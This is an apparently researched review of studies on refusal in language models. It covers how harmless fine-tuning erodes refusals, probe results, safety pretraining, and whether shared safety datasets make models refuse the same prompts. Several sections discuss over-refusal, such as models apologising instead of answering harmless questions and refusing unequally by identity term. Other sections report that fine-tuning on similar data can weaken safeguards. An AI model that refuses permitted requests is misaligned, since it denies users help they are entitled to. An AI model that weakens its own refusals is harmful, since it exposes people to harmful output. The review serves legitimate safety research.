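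Bhalla and colleagues removed this group, about 0.3% of the pairs, and trained again. The score was 3.91, no better than before. When they removed pairs by keyword instead, the score was 3.83.

Removing the pairs that seemed responsible also did little to reduce other narrow behaviours. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, DPO increased the number of non-working links in the model's answers from 37 to 412 across 100 prompts. Removing 9,732 pairs whose "chosen" answers contained links only reduced the number to 354. DPO also made the model better at recognising well-known AI tests from their descriptions, from 8% of cases to 25%. After the team removed the pairs that seemed responsible, the figure was 28%.

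Examples may have contributed to a behaviour even if it persists after they are removed, because other data may teach the same thing. Bhalla and colleagues found many more of the pond stories in the SFT data, so the model had already learned the genre before DPO. Other pairs that reward compliance with odd creative requests could then have strengthened it.

Adding examples instead tests whether they are enough to produce a behaviour. The team rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred style was to bring up goblins in unrelated topics. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers, and several remedies during DPO greatly reduced this. The researchers knew the cause because they had planted it, and they built their goblin detector from examples of the trait. With the pond stories, they had to infer the cause. A conclusive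 test would require removing the stories from both the SFT and the preference data, then retraining from the base model.

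## Does the effect survive further training?

A developer cannot control what others do with an open model after release. If a business fine-tunes the model on harmless customer-service conversations, the new model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original did. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of this. A developer who tests the fine-tuned model only on the new task will see its scores improve and have no reason to check whether it refuses fewer harmful requests.

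### Which harmless data weakens refusals?

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, from November 2026, covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Each run used only 1,600 examples. The team ran every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples.

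A judge model then labelled each model's answers to 288 harmful requests. The team counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the LoRA results for seven of the models.

| Dataset | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
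| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | Median rise of 15 points |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 | A few points, except in OLMo 2 13B |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points |

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after training on any of the three instruction datasets. Training all its weights instead of using LoRA raised the rate to between 54% and 84%. In the runs that weakened refusal, about 9 of the eventual 22 points of damage had appeared after 200 examples.

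The study does not explain why instruction data does more damage than task data. One plausible reason is that general instructions look more like harmful requests, since both often begin with "Write" or "Explain". Alpaca's answers also nearly always start helping immediately. If training a model to refuse harmful prompts can make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, then training it to comply with harmless prompts can presumably make it comply with similar harmful ones.

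However, task data is not always safe. GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the same Llama model continued to refuse harmful requests in the November study. The length of training may matter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models for five passes through each dataset and found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as before training.

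Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the new content or from the training process. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, so most of the damage seems to come from answers that are new to the model.

### What the model still recognises

A model that refuses less may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart but fail to refuse. To find out which, the November study used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. It trained the probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

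The probes read the activity at the last token of the request and again at the last token before the answer, after some formatting tokens that hand the turn to the assistant. At each point, the team calculated

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

and divided the result by its value in the original model. If the gap between the means halves and the standard deviation grows by 30%, for example, the model keeps 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of the original separation.

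At the end of the request, all 138 models kept between 97% and 113% of the separation, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more tended to keep less of the separation at this point (rank correlation −0.87).

One request asked for the best tools for scraping email addresses. It was scored on a scale where the original Llama's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the end of the request, the score was 0.84 before Alpaca training and 0.90 afterwards. At the point just before the answer, training reduced the score from 0.65 to 0.01, and the trained model supplied the list.

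The near-perfect separation partly reflects the choice of prompts, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% at the end of the request. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information, only that it is present.

Even so, the results suggest that safety data mainly teaches a model to refuse requests it can already recognize as harmful. This fits the evidence that models learn what harmful content looks like during pretraining, and that a few hundred examples are enough to make them refuse direct harmful requests. Further training on only a few examples may therefore be enough to undo the refusals. If so, covering more kinds of harm in a dataset would not necessarily make the refusals last.

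The same step may contribute to over-refusal. The probes classed only 1% to 6% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts as harmful at the end of the request, but 47% to 83% just before the answer, depending on the original model. At the end of the request, however, the probes also missed 49% to 73% of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so the signal at that point would not make a reliable filter by itself.

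### Seeds, languages and judges

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can lead to different conclusions about safety. In the November study, harmful compliance varied between the three seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, training weakened refusal, by the study's definition, with some seeds but not others.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on Dolly with five random seeds. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests, depending on the seed and on random sampling of its answers. With this much variation, a study that compares two safety datasets using one run each could easily conclude that the worse one is better. Fraser and colleagues describe the starting model as instruction-tuned but link to the base version, so it is unclear how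 much safety training it had before fine-tuning.

The measured effect can also depend on the language of the test. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it harmful prompts and had a safety classifier check the answers. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share hardly changed. The Korean share rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean, so a developer who tests only the languages in the training data could miss the problem.

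The classifier exaggerated the rise. Three Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points in one run where the classifier's figure was 14.1. One of the researchers read samples and saw no clear increase. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that were flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that the classifier was reacting partly to the answers' new style. Mixing copies of the original model's refusals into the training data reduced the Korean rise, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

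### Does dissimilar safety data last longer?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that refusals last longer when the safety data has little in common with the later training data. Its safety data was 7,774 BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama 2 Chat.

To measure similarity, they ran every example through a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. They recorded its internal activity at the last token of each answer, f, and scored each safety example s by

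similarity(s) = average of cos(f(s), f(t)) over all examples t in the later dataset.

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A safety example with cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to three later examples would score 0.4.

Hsiung and colleagues ranked the safety examples by this score and trained Llama 2 base models on the most similar, the least similar or a random selection, together with 52,000 ordinary conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to harmful answers after this fine-tuning.

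| Model and later data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

Training on the least similar examples produced safer models than training on the most similar ones in all four rows, and in four further comparisons with 1,000 examples. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13B model and SAMSum. Part of that gap probably existed before the later training, because the 13B models trained on the most similar examples already gave harmful answers to 16.7% of prompts on average, compared with 10.3% for the least similar. The 7B models are a fairer test because they started almost equal. Their gaps were 3 to 7 points. Different seeds alone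 could produce a gap of this size in any one comparison, but would be unlikely to produce gaps in the same direction every time.

Using all the safety data helped more than selecting it by similarity. The random selections also fit the theory poorly, since they should fall between the other two but did worst in three of the eight comparisons. Training on SAMSum did great damage even though summarising is a narrow task, which suggests that the division between instruction data and task data does not hold for every model.

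The theory also seems to conflict with *When Style Breaks Safety*, where safety examples in the same style as the new data preserved refusals best. But that study mixed the safety examples into the later training, whereas Hsiung's models saw them only beforehand. Both results could be right if matching examples teach a model well which requests to refuse, but later training on similar data easily overwrites what it learned.

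### Should safety data stay private?

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep safety data confidential, because people who can read it could create similar data to weaken a model. They also suggest that companies offering fine-tuning could keep several models trained on different safety data and give each customer the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's own data.

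Keeping safety data secret would prevent little of the accidental damage. In their own experiment, the 7B model trained on all the safety data went from 3% harmful answers to 32% after further training on Alpaca, which nobody had designed to resemble BeaverTails. In the November study, training on Alpaca weakened the safety of models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral, which do not publish their safety data, and of Ai2's OLMo 2, whose data is public. GSM8K weakened only OLMo 2, but one model is not enough to show that openness was the reason.

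Private data may not stay secret either. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily reproduce data from their post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The study recovered this data by comparing meaning, and a search for matching text would have missed at least 90% of it.

Publishing safety data, by contrast, has clear benefits. The McGill and Mila team could find the harmful "chosen" answers in HH-RLHF only because Anthropic had released them, and Goodfire's researchers needed Ai2's preference pairs to trace lost refusals. The similarity check also requires the safety data, so a small company cannot use it to test whether its own data is risky for a particular open model if the developer keeps its safety data secret.

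Secrecy is easier to justify for closed models, because the provider can run the check for its customers and outsiders cannot inspect the weights. For open models, secrecy might make the effect modestly more durable, but that does not seem worth losing the ability to find and correct errors.

### Safety from the first stage of training

If refusals are a thin layer added at the end, putting safety data into pretraining might make them last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and used a language model to turn harmful passages into three kinds of training text:

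- rewritten versions that keep the facts but explain the context and risks, such as a parent telling a child about a photograph of a lynching
- dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses
- educational articles about why such requests are wrong

The rewritten text, published as SafeWeb, contains over 100 billion tokens. The team also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful passages. SafeBeam, a method for generating answers, considers several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

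After pretraining, SafeLM and an ordinary model received the same kind of instruction training, on data that included WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded at each stage.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction and safety training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
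| After further training on GSM8K | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

Without SafeBeam, the rate for SafeLM rose from 0.7% to 23.0% after training on GSM8K, though Maini and colleagues describe the loss of safety as marginal. Safety pretraining reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The middle row also shows that a test before release can be misleading, since all the models looked safe at that point.

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data was not enough to keep the model safe after further training. A model pretrained only on the safest text reached 43.8% after training on GSM8K, worse than the ordinary model. Adding the rewritten passages lowered this to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the educational articles lowered it to 23.0%.

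*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why clean data can fail. The researchers trained small models on an invented medical world in which it is safe to state that a drug causes heart failure, but harmful to tell someone which drug to use for that purpose. Models that had seen only the safe statements could still work out the harmful answers. After harmless fine-tuning, these models gave harmful answers to 43% of harmful questions, compared with 62% for models trained on rewritten harmful statements. Inserting a short "safe" or "unsafe" verdict after each passage in pretraining reduced the rate to 2%. Real medical knowledge is much less neatly structured, but adding these verdicts also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on web text more resistant to harmless fine-tuning.

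The point in pretraining at which safety data is introduced may matter too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added SafeLM's safety data from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% preserved the most safety after training on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, adding the data from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

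Changing only the end of pretraining would be much cheaper. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on different text for the last 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques, based partly on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. After identical SFT, the two refused about equally often. Identical DPO on general preference data then cut refusals of harmful prompts by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. In a separate test, refusals fell by an average of 21 points in copies trained on safety text last, compared with 36 in copies trained on the same safety text before a final batch of web text.

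However, the safety copy also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The protection was also weaker when the model had already been trained on more text. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and only about 0.5 after 4 trillion, so a fully trained model would probably need far more safety text to benefit.

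## Does the same dataset make separately built models behave alike?

Developers start from different base models but often teach refusal with the same few public datasets. To the extent that this data determines what a model refuses, these models should make the same mistakes, and a gap found in one would probably exist in the others. Pretraining also affects refusal. Copies of one model that were trained on different text only at the very end of pretraining refused at different rates after identical DPO.

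Models can behave alike in several ways. They may have the same bias, such as refusing harmless questions about one religion more often than about another, refuse a similar share of prompts, or refuse the same prompts. Two models that each refuse 50 of the same 100 prompts have identical refusal rates, even if they never refuse the same prompt.

Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what a dataset contributes. Measuring its contribution requires experiments that change either the safety data or the base model while keeping the other fixed.

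### Three base models trained on HH-RLHF

After auditing HH-RLHF, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three base models on it: GPT-2 Large from OpenAI, Pythia 2.8B from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT 2.7B from Meta. They chose old models so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They trained each model with SFT on the "chosen" answers and then with DPO.

The team used three versions of the data. One had only the 118,263 helpfulness pairs, and another had all 160,800 training pairs. The third, a filtered version, left out every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". These pairs made up about 4% of the full set.

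Each model then answered every XSTest prompt 25 times, and a key-phrase search counted the refusals. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Helpfulness pairs only | Full HH-RLHF | Filtered HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 61.2 / 33.7 | 49.2 / 23.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4 / 0.1 | 44.2 / 16.0 | 39.3 / 17.2 |
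| OPT 2.7B | 1.0 / 0.1 | 62.5 / 26.0 | 59.3 / 21.4 |

All three models learned to refuse from the harmlessness pairs, but they did not refuse equally often. GPT-2 refused 17 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Pythia and 18 points more of the harmless ones, so it was no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. OPT refused about as many harmful prompts as GPT-2 but fewer harmless ones. Some of these differences may come from the training settings, which the team tested only on GPT-2.

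The models also learned to apologise instead of answering some harmless questions. Asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia apologised and said it didn't understand the question. GPT-2 gave a similar reply when asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films. When trained on the helpfulness pairs alone, both models had tried to answer these questions. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers after training on the full set, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness pairs.

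This similarity almost certainly comes from the data, because a large share of the "chosen" harmlessness answers are failures of this kind. The refusal rates in the table therefore include many answers that show confusion rather than a judgement about harm.

The same data had very unequal effects on another test. Each model continued each toxic passage 25 times, and a classifier scored every continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Compared with helpfulness training alone, the full set lowered GPT-2's average worst score per passage by 0.33, from 0.52 to 0.19. The other two models' scores fell by only 0.18 and 0.10.

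### Unequal refusals by identity term

Chehbouni and colleagues tested for bias by inserting each of the 50 identity terms into 25 harmless XSTest prompts, which are nonsensical questions about discrimination against a real group. After training on the full set, GPT-2 refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". The questions were otherwise the same, so the identity term must have caused the difference.

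A likely explanation is that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the prompts of the dataset's harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness part. A model could learn to associate some groups with conversations that end in an apology. The team found that refusal rates broadly followed this imbalance, and that filtering lowered those rates for nearly all the terms.

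It is less clear whether the three models share this bias, because the team gives exact rates by identity term only for GPT-2. On XSTest's ordinary harmless prompts, filtering reduced refusals by 11 points in GPT-2 and 5 in OPT but raised them by 1 point in Pythia. If the identity terms cause needless refusals, the size of the effect varies between models.

Filtering also reduced refusals of harmful prompts in all three models. In GPT-2, these refusals fell by 12 points, slightly more than refusals of harmless prompts, so the filtered data may have made the model less likely to refuse prompts in general. Training a version with a random 4% of pairs removed would have helped to test this, but the team did not do so. The team intended the filtered set only as a test of what the identity terms do, not as an improvement on HH-RLHF.

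### The same safety data in 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which prompts were refused by 150 models of one billion parameters each. The HH-RLHF experiment did not make this comparison.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of base models that Ai2 built to compare pretraining datasets. It covers 25 versions of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each. The runs differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 75 base models twice, first with Tülu 3's SFT data, including its safety mixture, and then with DPO on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B. The two copies of each base model differ only in the order of the training examples.

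Every model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times each. WildGuard, the judge model, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every prompt, such as 65% if 13 of the 20 answers were not refusals. The team then calculated the correlation between the rates of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means one model's rates perfectly predict the other's, and 0 means no linear relationship.

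The correlation between two models' refusal rates doesn't depend on how often each model refuses overall. If one model refuses every prompt exactly 20 percentage points less often than another, their rates still correlate at 1. A high correlation means that the prompts one model refuses less often tend to be the ones the other refuses less often too.

With only 20 answers per prompt, chance alone keeps even two identical models below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues first measured how consistent each model is with itself. They split its answers into two halves and calculated the correlation h between the rates from each half. The reliability of the full set of 20 answers is then

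ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

The corrected correlation between models a and b is

r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b),

where r is the ordinary correlation. If a model's halves correlate at 0.89, for example, its reliability is 1.78/1.89, or 0.94. An ordinary correlation of 0.77 between two models with this reliability becomes 0.77/0.94, or 0.82.

The table shows the average corrected correlation for each kind of pair. The last column covers prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and shows the share that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

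| What the two models have in common, besides fine-tuning data | Corrected correlation | Weak prompts in common |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two copies of one pretraining run were almost interchangeable. Separate runs on the same data differed noticeably, and changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. This order of similarity held for all 25 versions of the data. Models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, tested on one version, showed a similar gap between copies and separate runs.

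The pretraining data had a small effect partly because the datasets Chang and colleagues compared often overlapped. Many of the 25 versions are filtered or mixed forms of the same few web collections. Models trained on the most unusual version, which kept only the top 3% of documents according to a classifier for educational text, had a correlation of just 0.647 with the other models.

Models from separate runs rarely gave opposite results. In pairs with the same pretraining data, only about 0.2% of prompts were refused at most 10% of the time by one model and at least 90% of the time by the other. Models differed more in which template they refused least, among the 91 reusable templates behind some of the prompts. A second copy of the same run had the same least-refused template in 67% of cases, but a separate run on the same data did in only 27%. A developer who fixes one model's worst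 weakness may therefore miss another's, even if both models learned from the same safety data.

### What makes one run different from another?

Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with the original seed, code and data, but this did not reproduce its behaviour. After fine-tuning, the behaviour of models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the correlation between runs with different seeds (0.814) than between copies of one run (0.985). Small differences in the order of a graphics chip's calculations had changed the weights from the first training step, and the runs then diverged. Using only the same starting weights, or only the same text order, had no detectable effect either.

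About half of the disagreement between runs could be traced to one internal value, which is how strongly a model's activity on a prompt points along that model's refusal direction. For each prompt, the team adjusted this value in one model to match its relative strength in a model from another run. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation between the two models from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90.

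To judge the size of the change, they compared it with the most it could plausibly achieve, which was the correlation between two copies of one run:

share = (correlation after − correlation before) / (correlation between copies − correlation before).

With typical values, this is (0.90 − 0.82)/(0.98 − 0.82) = 0.5, and the average over 12 pairs was 0.49. Giving the values to the wrong prompts made the models much less alike, so it mattered which prompt got which value. Separate runs seem to learn the same general way of refusing but differ in how strongly particular prompts trigger it.

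### Similar refusal rates are a weaker test

The models' overall rates of non-refusal on the adversarial prompts, as labelled by the judge, were fairly close. Averaged over the six models for each version of the pretraining data, the rate was between 46% and 58% for 24 of the 25 versions and 66% for the other.

After a correction for the judge's errors, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in these rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the fine-tuning examples for 19%. These estimates are very uncertain, but the run had a considerable effect with either judge, and with the other judge, Qwen3Guard, it mattered more than the data. When the team compared two versions of the pretraining data using only one model from each, it ranked them in the opposite order from the full set of models 23% of the time.

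The judge, WildGuard, also overcounts failures. In a sample of 383 answers, weighted to represent all the models, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while people labelled 30% that way. If the judge makes the same error on near-identical answers, two copies of one run could look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. The ordinary correlation was still higher for copies than for separate runs, by 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge's errors therefore don't account for the gap, though its size is uncertain.

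### How much of the likeness comes from the prompts?

Some of a 0.8 correlation between models that share safety data would appear with any safety data, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the shared data makes them alike. If every model refuses 40 of 100 prompts because they are plainly harmful and answers another 40 because they are plainly harmless, two models that refuse or answer the other 20 at random, with even odds, will still agree on about 90 prompts.

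Chang and colleagues could estimate part of this effect because 1,212 of their prompts combine one of 300 requests with one of the 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how much each template and each request raised or lowered the non-refusal rate, then subtracted both effects. The remainder shows how the model reacts to a particular combination. For example, if a model's average is 50%, a template adds 20 points and a request takes away 10, the expected rate is 60%. An actual rate of 75% leaves a remainder of 15 points.

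After this subtraction, the correlation between separate runs fell from 0.772 to 0.421 for models with the same pretraining data, and from 0.741 to 0.365 for models with different pretraining data. Copies of one run still correlated at 0.946. Much of the similarity between separate runs therefore comes from some templates and requests being harder for all the models to refuse.

The remaining 0.4 or so does not measure the safety data's influence. Safety data that includes many similar prompts can make a template easy to refuse, and the subtraction removes that effect too. The models also shared an architecture, general instructions and preference pairs, any of which could have made them behave more alike.

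A comparison with Ai2's own OLMo 2 1B suggests that models behave less alike when they are built more differently. Ai2 pretrained that model separately but fine-tuned it with nearly the same recipe. The 150 models' correlations with its DPO version averaged 0.636 and ranged from 0.443 to 0.704.

### Replacing the safety data

The most direct evidence comes from a further experiment in which Chang and colleagues changed only the safety data used in SFT. They removed Tülu 3's 110,800 safety examples and added the same number from other public sources:

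- 44,621 from PKU-SafeRLHF
- 38,194 from Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2, a set that NVIDIA used in training its own models
- 10,187 from BeaverTails
- 9,064 from the safety data for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models
- 8,734 from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF

Both mixtures contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts, but their sources weren't the only difference between them. Tülu 3's data also contained refusals of 10,087 harmless prompts, while the replacement had none. The other 755,338 SFT examples and the DPO stage stayed the same.

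The team fine-tuned three base models on the replacement mixture. Each base model came from a separate pretraining run on the same version of the data. The table compares the resulting models with others from the same three runs that were trained on Tülu 3's safety data.

| Safety data | Same pretraining run | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's for both models | 0.985 | 0.814 |
| The replacement for both models | 0.966 | 0.788 |
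| One model with each | 0.558 | 0.470 |

Changing the safety data made models differ more than changing the pretraining run did, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues had predicted. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety mixtures had a correlation of 0.558, which is 0.256 lower than for models from separate runs that both used Tülu 3's data. Chang and colleagues therefore limited their main conclusion, that the pretraining run matters most, to models with the same fine-tuning data.

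The most direct evidence is in the last column, where separate runs correlated at about 0.8 when they had the same safety data and at 0.47 when they did not. Sharing a safety dataset made these models more alike in which prompts they refused.

Nearly all of the change was on one kind of prompt. The adversarial prompts came from WildJailbreak's test set and HarmBench, and the next table shows the correlations for each source separately.

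| Pair of models | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, both with Tülu 3's safety data | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Separate runs, both with the replacement | 0.778 | 0.772 |
| Same run, one model with each | 0.390 | 0.821 |

Changing the safety data altered a model's refusals slightly less than a new pretraining run did on the HarmBench prompts, but far more on the WildJailbreak prompts. Tülu 3's safety mixture includes about 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, while the replacement mixture includes none. A safety dataset may therefore make models behave alike mainly on prompts that resemble its own.

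That cannot be the whole explanation, because separate runs trained on the replacement data also agreed well on the WildJailbreak prompts (0.778). Each mixture may teach its own pattern of refusals on these prompts, even without examples from the same source. Some of the removed prompts also remained in about 4% of the DPO pairs.

Models still showed some trace of their pretraining run after the fine-tuning data changed. Chang and colleagues compared 12 models trained on the replacement data with models from all 75 pretraining runs that had been trained on Tülu 3's data. Each of the 12 most closely matched the model from its own pretraining run, but only narrowly. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, the method found the correct run just 14% of the time, compared with 98% when both models had been trained on Tülu 3's data.

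The models trained on the replacement data also refused more adversarial prompts, although Chang and colleagues expected them to refuse fewer. The judge's average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. The true difference is probably smaller, because people who checked samples agreed with 53% of the judge's non-refusal labels for the original 150 models and 76% for the models trained on the replacement data. Multiplying by these shares gives non-refusal rates of about 26% and 19%.

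The replacement data also produced less uniform refusal rates. The team tried it on models pretrained on two more versions of the data, and the rates measured by the judge for the three versions were 25%, 36% and 38%. With Tülu 3's safety data, they had been 49%, 52% and 52%. Models that share a safety dataset can therefore still refuse at different rates, and the size of the difference can depend on the dataset.

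These results come from small models and one replacement mixture. The mixture has five sources, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed the models' refusals, or whether the change came from the prompts, the answers or the lack of examples that refuse harmless prompts.

### Do the annotators leave a mark?

Models trained on the same preference data also learn from the same people's choices. Americans wrote or labelled much of the early public safety data, so models trained on it might share some of those people's attitudes, including on subjects the data doesn't cover.

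One small experiment tested this idea with ordinary conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated models' answers. It excluded conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used about 600 preference pairs from people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Four versions of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, were then trained with DPO, each on one country's pairs.

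The four models then answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. If the raters' nationality had affected the models, each model's answers should have been closest to those of people from its raters' country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British versions had an advantage of about 0.02 on their own country's opinions, and the Mexican and Chilean versions did slightly worse on theirs, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

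All four models were closest to American and British opinion, whichever country their raters came from. They had the same base model, so this leaning probably came from its earlier training and outweighed the raters' influence.

The raters had at most a slight effect on style. The American version used more colons and the British version more question marks, but a classifier using 22 such features identified the right version only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

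This is weak evidence against a lasting influence from annotators, because the experiment used only 600 pairs and did not measure refusals. HH-RLHF is more than 250 times larger, and its labellers' choices did noticeably affect models, making them apologise needlessly. However, those apologies came from the unusual task the labellers were given, not necessarily from their nationality.

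## Do released models refuse alike, and is shared data the reason?

Released models differ widely in how often they refuse. There is much less evidence on whether they refuse the same requests. In controlled experiments, small models became more alike when they learned from the same safety data. Released models could also resemble each other because they learned from the same teacher model or web text, or because their developers tuned them to do well on the same tests.

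### Differences in refusal rates

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights. They collected over 7 million answers to prompts from four tests, and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of the results as percentages. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about groups of people.

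| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts answered unsafely | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
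| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.1 | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 | 50.0 |

Across all the models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (correlation −0.03). For example, Airavata, an Indian model, refused about 40% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

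Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal varies less within a model family than between families. This holds for Qwen, whose five models refused between 2.6% and 3.4% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts. But the four Llama models ranged from 2.0% to 17.1%, a range that includes every Qwen model and Gemma 2. Their statistical test compares only three small Llama models with three small Qwen models. It gives p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and p = 0.14 for unsafe answers, so chance could explain both differences.

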